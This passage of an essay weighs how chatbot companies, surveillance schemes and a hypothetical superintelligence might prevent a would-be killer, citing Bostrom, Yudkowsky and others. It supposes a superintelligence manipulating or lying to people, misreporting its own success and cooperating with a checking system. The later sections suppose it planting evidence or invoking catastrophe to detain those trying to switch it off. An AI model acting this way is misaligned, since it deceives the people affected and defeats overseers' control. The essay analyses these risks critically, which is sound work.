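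One argument against reporting users is privacy. People use chatbots to confess thoughts they would never act on, draft crime novels and write about people who have hurt them. If they expect a stranger to read these messages and perhaps call the police, many will stop writing them, including some whom a conversation would have calmed. Companies also refer users to the police without a warrant, which police in many countries would need to obtain the same messages themselves. Governments requested the content of OpenAI users' data 146 times in the first six months of 2026. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the next three months, so it may now volunteer information about violence more often than governments ask to see what users wrote.

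A lower threshold for reporting may also miss the people it is meant to catch. Adam Hadley, who runs the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, told the inquiry that anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and question it repeatedly on their own computer. Nobody reviews those conversations, so someone planning an attack has a strong reason to switch to such a model. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary probably won't think of it.

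Companies can use milder measures on weaker evidence. OpenAI already notifies parents in some cases when it finds that a teenager may be in acute distress. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. An alert is less drastic than a police visit, but it could be dangerous if the teenager wants to hurt the parent who receives it.

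The mildest response to Marek was to have somebody talk to him, which a chatbot is already doing. It could ask what has happened, urge him to ring a friend and tell him plainly that his messages are alarming. OpenAI's October measures will instead let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company has not defined the warning signs. Ending the chat makes sense if ChatGPT is reinforcing the fixation, as British Columbia alleges it did at Tumbler Ridge, but it would leave nobody trying to talk Marek out of his plan if the chatbot was the only one doing so.

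## Giving the power to prevent to a superintelligence

A company that runs a chatbot can report Marek to the police, but it can't stop him. Some writers have imagined systems that could watch everyone and stop any person from acting. Two well-known proposals would give an authority far more power than any police force has, though both rely less on forecasts than one might expect.

### Bostrom's freedom tags

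In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In a large population, a few people would use it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, even if it killed them. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual", and no threat of punishment would deter them all.

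Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough from its present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

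If individuals could easily cause mass destruction, he argues, states would have to watch people closely enough to intercept "anybody who begins preparing an act of mass destruction". He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon":

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to a computer system.
2. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer".
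3. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, the police or a drone.
4. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings to stop, the police may arrest him.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately. He estimates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks it might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

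The tags respond to what people do. If Marek sat at home hating his partner, nothing would happen, but if he loaded a gun and put on his coat, an officer would speak to him before anyone used force.

Bostrom also describes how a frightened state without universal monitoring might act on forecasts, imprisoning anyone judged, from "unreliable indicators", to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. At exactly 1%, it would imprison 99 harmless people for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning innocent people in roughly that proportion. In milder versions, the state would bar suspects from getting the materials for an attack, or make only suspects wear the monitoring tags.

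These two measures show that watching and forecasting can partly replace each other. An authority that sees every preparation for harm can wait until someone starts preparing, rather than guess in advance who will, as it must when it sees little.

Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether states should build such a system. He warns that it could help despots suppress rebellion and could make people afraid to hold unpopular opinions. A state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, because a dangerous discovery might allow only hours or days to respond. But that would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. To reduce this risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision.

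*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) takes the danger seriously but calls this remedy extreme and doubts that any benefit would justify it. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely to find technologies that make its destruction nearly inevitable. Nobody knows which hypothesis is closer to the truth. He suggests that people's intuitions depend partly on their training, since physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce shockingly large effects.

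Cheap vaccines, good masks and better air filters could also make a pathogen much less deadly without anyone watching the people who might release it. Bostrom can reply that if such defences were good enough, the pathogen wouldn't be a black ball. That answers the objection for his worst case, but governments would still have to know they were in it before they built a system that might be impossible to dismantle.

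### The Sysop Scenario

Bostrom's freedom officers are human. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, described the Sysop Scenario, in which a superintelligence would block acts that violate other people's rights, without human officers. A sysop, or system operator, is the administrator who decides what the users of a computer system may do, and the superintelligence would have that role in the physical world.

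Computer permissions take effect when someone attempts an action. A user may want to delete a colleague's files, but the system blocks the deletion only when the user enters the command. If the Sysop worked the same way, Marek could plan the murder, set out armed and pull the trigger, but the gun would not fire. The Sysop would need the power to stop the effects of his decision, but it wouldn't have to predict the decision.

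A superintelligence would have to stop some acts before they violated anyone's rights. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) is a blog post by someone who recalls hearing Yudkowsky present the idea of such a superintelligence, the Sysop, in about 2001. As the blogger remembers it, the Sysop's tasks included preventing rogue AIs. A rogue superintelligence might be impossible to stop once it was running, so the Sysop would have to prevent people from building one. Building one might not in itself violate anyone's rights, so the Sysop would be acting on a prediction.

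Yudkowsky's supporters and critics argued on internet mailing lists about whether anyone should want this. One supporter, Brian Atkins, said he didn't relish having to protect himself constantly from everyone who couldn't be trusted with advanced technology. He asked, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" In *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, Sandberg (2001) replied, "Stable states are dead states", and thought there was another possibility. Atkins was assuming that a world without a single controller must eventually destroy itself. This is a stronger claim than Bostrom's, because Bostrom leaves open whether black balls exist.

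Another participant, Jim Fehlinger, worried that a permanent Sysop might change unforeseeably over an immense period and need correcting. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (Yudkowsky, 2001), Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that anyone would program it to stop. He answered that a Sysop would be a "Friendly" superintelligence, roughly one whose aims are good for people. People would then have no other protection if those aims were wrong. Yudkowsky soon revised his own account of the right aims. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he joked that his updated description of Friendliness should last until late June, then added that it had lasted two days.

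### An agent fast enough to wait

Human officials act early largely because they may fail later. In the earlier example of a thousand people like Marek, waiting until they set out armed led to six more deaths, because officers at the door were slightly less reliable than a cell. If a superintelligence could stop people at the door as reliably as a cell could, detaining them on the first day would save no more lives, whether the forecast was 0.30 or 0.99. So the better a system is at stopping an attack as it begins, the weaker its case for using force because of a forecast.

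But a superintelligence that can think fast can't necessarily act fast. A bullet crosses a room in about a hundredth of a second. A superintelligence might work out what to do in that time, but it would still need some way to act in the room, such as a lock on the trigger or a machine to push the partner aside. It could leave Marek and everyone else free until the last moment only if it had such devices wherever people could hurt each other, which would give it far more control over the world around them.

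Waiting also has drawbacks, even if the system always prevents the killing. The partner may have a gun pointed at them before the system steps in. And if it stops Marek as he pulls the trigger, he has still committed attempted murder and may spend many years in prison. Suppose the system knew on the first day that a visit from an old friend would change his mind, but said nothing for a month. It would have saved the partner's life but let Marek ruin his own. The system can delay using force because it can act quickly, but that doesn't justify delaying a conversation that could change Marek's mind.

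However fast the system is, it cannot stop some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, at a late stage. The creation of a rival superintelligence may be another such harm, since the rival might copy itself to other computers within seconds. In these cases, the system must stop people during preparation or make the preparation impossible.

### Knowing which words will work

Talking to Marek has been the mildest response throughout. It becomes less mild if the speaker can predict the effect of every sentence.

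Suppose Marek's forecast is 0.99 if everyone leaves him alone, and a superintelligence has compared three messages. If it tells him the forecast and offers a mediator for the lawsuit, the probability falls to 0.20. If it plays him a recording of his dead mother asking him to be kind, the probability falls to 0.02. If it falsely tells him that his partner has a fatal illness, the probability falls to 0.001.

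The lie is the easiest to judge. It gets Marek to spare his partner by keeping him from understanding his own situation, so it can be justified, if at all, only as a lesser evil. The recording is harder to judge, because it is genuine and might remind Marek of something he values. But the system searched through everything that could move Marek and picked the recording because it worked, not because kindness is a good reason to settle a lawsuit.

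A good friend does something similar. She knows that Marek hates being lectured, so she takes him fishing and lets him talk. Few people would call that control, even if she could predict how the day would end. Predicting Marek's choice doesn't by itself turn persuasion into control, and the choice can still be his own.

Marek's friend and a superintelligence differ in how much else they could make him do. His friend can help him see sense by taking him somewhere else, but she probably couldn't talk him into robbing a bank that way. A superintelligence might be able to talk him into either sparing his partner or killing. If it could produce either result at will, the outcome would depend on the system's goals and very little on Marek's judgement.

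It might seem enough for the system to play the recording and then tell Marek that it chose the recording because it predicted that hearing it would stop him. Disclosure would rule out the lie, which works only if he doesn't know about it. It would also let him get angry, ask someone else's opinion or refuse to hear more.

Telling Marek how the system is influencing him would not be enough, because the system could also predict how he would react to being told. It could search for messages that would still work after he heard why it chose them, and word the disclosure so that its honesty moved him. He would know about the influence but be no better able to resist it, just as a smoker can understand addiction and still want a cigarette.

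Other limits would help more. The system could say only true things that bear on Marek's decision, let him end the conversation, and leave the choice of words to a person he trusts. But if the honest message leaves the probability of a killing at 0.20 and the recording would lower it to 0.02, using the honest message would result in about 18 more killings per 100 such men, unless someone also guards the partners. A guard is therefore useful partly because he makes it possible to speak honestly to Marek without the partner's life depending on whether the message works.

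More would be at stake in persuading a whole population. Bostrom considers making people less willing to cause mass destruction, but expects this to help little. Even halving the number of willing people might reduce the risk from technologies that individuals could use by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing person or a great many. If the possible numbers span three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing people lowers it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 5–10% of that range.

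He makes an exception for "extremely effective means", which a superintelligence might have if it knew what to say to each person. But it would have to reach every dangerous person, and perhaps everyone who might become dangerous. A system that could do that could also change how people vote, and they might never notice that they had once disagreed with the system.

### Watching everyone to find Marek

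The forecaster had to find Marek before it could estimate the risk he posed. Nothing distinguished him from millions of other people until his first alarming message, so a system would have to read everyone's messages to catch that one.

In *To Preempt a Thief*, the media scholar Mark Andrejevic (2017) argues that attempts to stop crimes just before they happen typically involve watching the whole population, because suspects can be identified only by comparison with everybody else. He contrasts this with a visible camera, which works by making people behave. When a Chicago police officer visited 22-year-old Robert McDaniel to say that the police were watching him, the warning at least gave him a chance to react. A system that secretly watches everyone and relies on stopping them in time doesn't need them to change their behaviour, so there is less reason to warn them.

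Watching so many people would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a system wrongly suspected the average person only once in a thousand years. With eight billion people, it would still make eight million mistakes a year, or about 22,000 a day. Most people might put up with this if each mistake led to a polite question through a tag, but if each led to armed police at the door, some of the people wrongly suspected would die.

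One defence of such a system is that only a machine would see most of the information. The superintelligence could read all private messages and tell humans about a person only when their predicted risk of causing harm passed a threshold. This would spare people much embarrassment, but it wouldn't remove the power that comes with access. Anyone who could change the threshold, or the kind of conduct the system looked for, could immediately use it to search for strikers or adulterers.

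Nielsen thinks people should at least try to design surveillance that protects liberty. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that a system would detect catastrophic threats while leaving people's present freedoms intact. He thinks there are obvious improvements to make, because most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight. He is also surprised by how little harm companies such as Apple and Google seem to have done with what they know about people. That is limited reassurance because, as he says, Apple has no power of life and death over him.

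A less intrusive alternative is to watch people only after somebody reports them. If Marek frightened his sister and she rang a helpline, the system could then ask a court for access to his messages. This would leave nearly everyone else alone, but it would miss people who frighten nobody, who may include as many as a third of mass attackers. That gap may be acceptable when the threat is a single murder. If the threat is a pathogen, the gap is a stronger argument for watching laboratories and suppliers than for watching everyone at home.

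### Contesting a forecast that nobody can check

Beyleveld and Brownsword propose three principles for preventive measures. The state must show beyond reasonable doubt that the person would otherwise commit a serious crime, it must restrict him no more than necessary, and he must be able to demand its reasons and challenge them. The first principle protects Marek if the forecast is 0.30, but at 0.99 he would probably have to rely on the third.

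A superintelligence could make that right hard to use. Andrejevic warns that automated decisions can rest on information "too voluminous for any individual or group of individuals to comprehend". If Marek asks why his figure is 0.99, the true reason may be a pattern in ten million small facts. The system could give him a short explanation, but might choose it because it would satisfy him or the judge. Beyleveld and Brownsword hold that if the state can't explain how its algorithm works, it needs something more than the algorithm, even if this makes prevention less effective.

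Letting human reviewers overrule the system also creates a problem, because even good reviewers could release far more dangerous people than harmless ones. Suppose the system is right in 999,000 of a million interventions, and reviewers catch 90% of its mistakes while wrongly overturning only 5% of its correct decisions. That would be impressive for people checking a mind far superior to their own. Yet they would release 900 harmless people and 49,950 dangerous ones. Fewer than one in fifty of their reversals would be right, and politicians would soon question whether reviewers should have this power.

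Without reviewers, people might not notice if the system got worse. Its own account of its successes would be poor evidence. Andrejevic reports that researchers behind a system for directing police patrols in Los Angeles credited it with 4.3 fewer crimes a week, a fall of 7.4%, compared with the number expected if officers had not patrolled the chosen areas. Such claims depend on an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. If a superintelligence made the forecast, carried out the intervention and then estimated what it had prevented, it could report a perfect record regardless of how well it had done.

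A second system, built by different people and trained on different data, could check the first. If the two disagreed about Marek, officials would have a reason to wait. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because both systems might have learned the same mistake from old police files, or might cooperate with each other.

It would be better to give human reviewers questions they can answer. A judge can't work out whether a predicted probability of 0.99 should have been 0.40, but she can find out whether Marek set out with a gun, whether he sent a message the system attributes to him, and whether anyone offered him a mediator. Requiring conduct before intervening gives other people something to check, and this reason for the requirement doesn't depend on free will or desert.

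### Taking away the option to do wrong

Unlike the measures so far, which deal with people one at a time, practical preclusion makes the harmful act impossible for everyone. The Sysop would be an extreme form. Beyleveld and Brownsword give more modest examples. After a man drove into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge in 2017, one possible response was to put up concrete barriers. Engineers might also one day design self-driving vehicles that nobody can use as weapons.

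A criminal law forbids an act and threatens punishment for it. A barrier doesn't rely on giving people a reason to behave well, so it works equally against those who would ignore one. It therefore can't produce a false positive in the usual sense, but people who would never have done wrong may still lose something important.

One possible loss is the chance to act well for good reasons. The philosopher Shannon Vallor imagines an Athens whose laws guide people so smoothly that they almost never do wrong, yet none of them can explain why their actions are good. Beyleveld and Brownsword take this loss seriously because if nobody can steal, honest people can no longer show that they are honest, and over time they may stop thinking of honesty as a duty. People who would steal if they could may also go unnoticed, so nobody tries to change their minds.

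The argument is much less convincing about murder. Marek's neighbours can be good neighbours even if their guns don't work on people. Without that one terrible option, they still have many moral choices, since they can lie, keep promises, betray friends and forgive debts. Beyleveld and Brownsword accept that teaching an offender to respect others after the crime may be too late for the innocent people he harmed.

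Protecting people's ability to disobey unjust laws is a stronger reason to keep some wrongs possible. Beyleveld and Brownsword cite the writer Evgeny Morozov's example of Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955. Sensors and facial recognition might have kept her from reaching the seat, so no driver would have had to order her out of it. An unjust law may last longer if nobody can break it and become famous for doing so.

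Beyleveld and Brownsword think preclusion should probably be a last resort where people reasonably doubt that the restriction protects anything essential, though not in general. They also think it should be clear to everyone why the option was removed. Bostrom's argument supports a similar limit, since it favours the power to suppress only acts that a very large majority, such as more than 99% of the population, strongly condemns. Murder would meet that test, but a Black passenger sitting at the front of a segregated bus in Alabama would not have, because Black residents were far more than 1% of the population.

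Even for murder, somebody must decide exactly what to make impossible. A gun that can't fire at people can't protect a woman whose husband is trying to kill her, and a surgeon can't operate with a knife that can't enter a body. Narrower preclusion causes fewer of these problems, so a metal detector at the partner's office is much easier to defend than control over every weapon on Earth. A superintelligence could allow more exceptions than a concrete barrier can, but it would then be judging individual people again, and could misjudge them.

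### Four rules for using force

Suppose people could set a rule for when a superintelligence may use force against Marek. Whatever rule they chose, the superintelligence could still talk to him honestly and guard his partner.

- Under **the attempt rule**, it may use force only once Marek has begun the attack, which here includes setting out armed to kill.
- Under **the step rule**, it may act once he has culpably done something towards the killing, such as buying ammunition for it. This comes close to Ferzan's liability to prevention.
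- Under **the sliding rule**, the required probability rises with the burden on Marek. Say that taking his gun requires 0.25, stopping him in the street 0.50 and a month's detention 0.95, and that the system may use a measure only if nothing milder would work.
- Under **the catastrophe rule**, the sliding rule applies except when the harm would be enormous. The system may then detain people on much lower probabilities, say 0.01.

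| Rule | Nothing done, 0.99 | Ammunition bought for the killing, 0.60 | Armed and on his way, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | No force | No force | Stop him |
| Step | No force | Take the gun | Stop him |
| Sliding | Detain him if nothing milder would work | Take the gun | Stop him |
| Catastrophe | The same, since one murder isn't a catastrophe | Take the gun | Stop him |

At his original forecast of 0.30 if no one intervenes, Marek would keep his gun under the first two rules and could lose it under the other two.

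**The attempt rule** gives Marek the longest time to change his mind. If the system can reliably stop a murderer with a gun at the last moment, waiting would lead to few deaths. Waiting could be disastrous if the weapon is a pathogen, because the attempt may be just opening a bottle on a train.

**The step rule** allows intervention before a catastrophe if the person has to prepare for it. Someone who grows a pathogen in order to release it has taken a culpable step weeks before the release, and Bostrom's own tags respond to people who begin preparing. The rule misses people who can cause a catastrophe without preparing, such as a researcher who has worked lawfully with a deadly virus for years and suddenly decides to take it home. The two-person rule for laboratory stores would deal with much of that danger. The step rule's main drawback is the loss of privacy, since the system must learn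 both that Marek bought ammunition and why.

**The sliding rule** could save a partner whom no guard could protect, but it would give Marek no dependable way to stay free. **The catastrophe rule** also covers the researcher with the virus, but it would confine perhaps 99 harmless people for each dangerous one, even if the forecasts are right.

#### If the forecaster is mistaken

Suppose the system predicts that each of 1,000 people who have done nothing has a 0.99 probability of causing harm, when the true probability is 0.01. If nothing milder seemed likely to work, the sliding rule would let the system detain all of them, including the 990 who would have harmed no one. The attempt and step rules wouldn't let it use force against any of them on the forecast alone.

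The catastrophe rule could fail on a much larger scale. If the system wrongly estimated that one person in every 10,000 had a 0.01 chance of causing a catastrophe, it could detain 800,000 people worldwide. No catastrophe would follow, and the system could present that as proof that the detentions had worked. If the system instead underestimated the risk, the rule would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because the system wouldn't know whom to detain.

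#### If its aims are bad

A superintelligence with bad aims might ignore any rule. The rules would still matter if it had to keep people's cooperation for a while, because some excuses are easier to expose than others.

To justify intervening against Marek under the attempt rule, a superintelligence would have to claim that he had attacked someone, and witnesses might contradict it. Under the step rule, it could plant a message on his phone or talk him into buying the ammunition, so investigators would have to check its conversations with him as well as his conduct. Under the sliding rule, it would only need to state a number for the risk he posed.

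The catastrophe rule would give a superintelligence the best excuse for misusing its power. The system could say that a group of scientists was about to discover a way for anyone to kill millions, and that it couldn't give details without spreading the method. The need for secrecy might be real. Bostrom describes the same dilemma for a physicist who discovers an easy way to make nuclear bombs and can't fully explain the danger to his colleagues without making it worse. But the scientists might really be the people trying to switch the system off. So the catastrophe rule fails worst of the four in both cases, although it is the only one written for the harms that frighten people most.

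People who want to keep the exception could narrow it. It might allow the system to seal a laboratory for 48 hours but not to imprison anyone. It might also require several governments to approve each use and publish the reasons once the danger had passed. If a forecast was wrong, most of the people affected would lose only two days' work.

None of these rules settles how much physical power the system should have. The attempt rule is the kindest to Marek, but to follow it everywhere, a superintelligence would need to be able to stop any gun in the world at the last second. If its aims were bad, that power would make it more dangerous than a system that was allowed to detain people early but could only send emails. For an ordinary murder, people could separate forecasting from physical power by having a superintelligence make the forecast and talk to Marek while human officers who didn't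 answer to it guarded the door.
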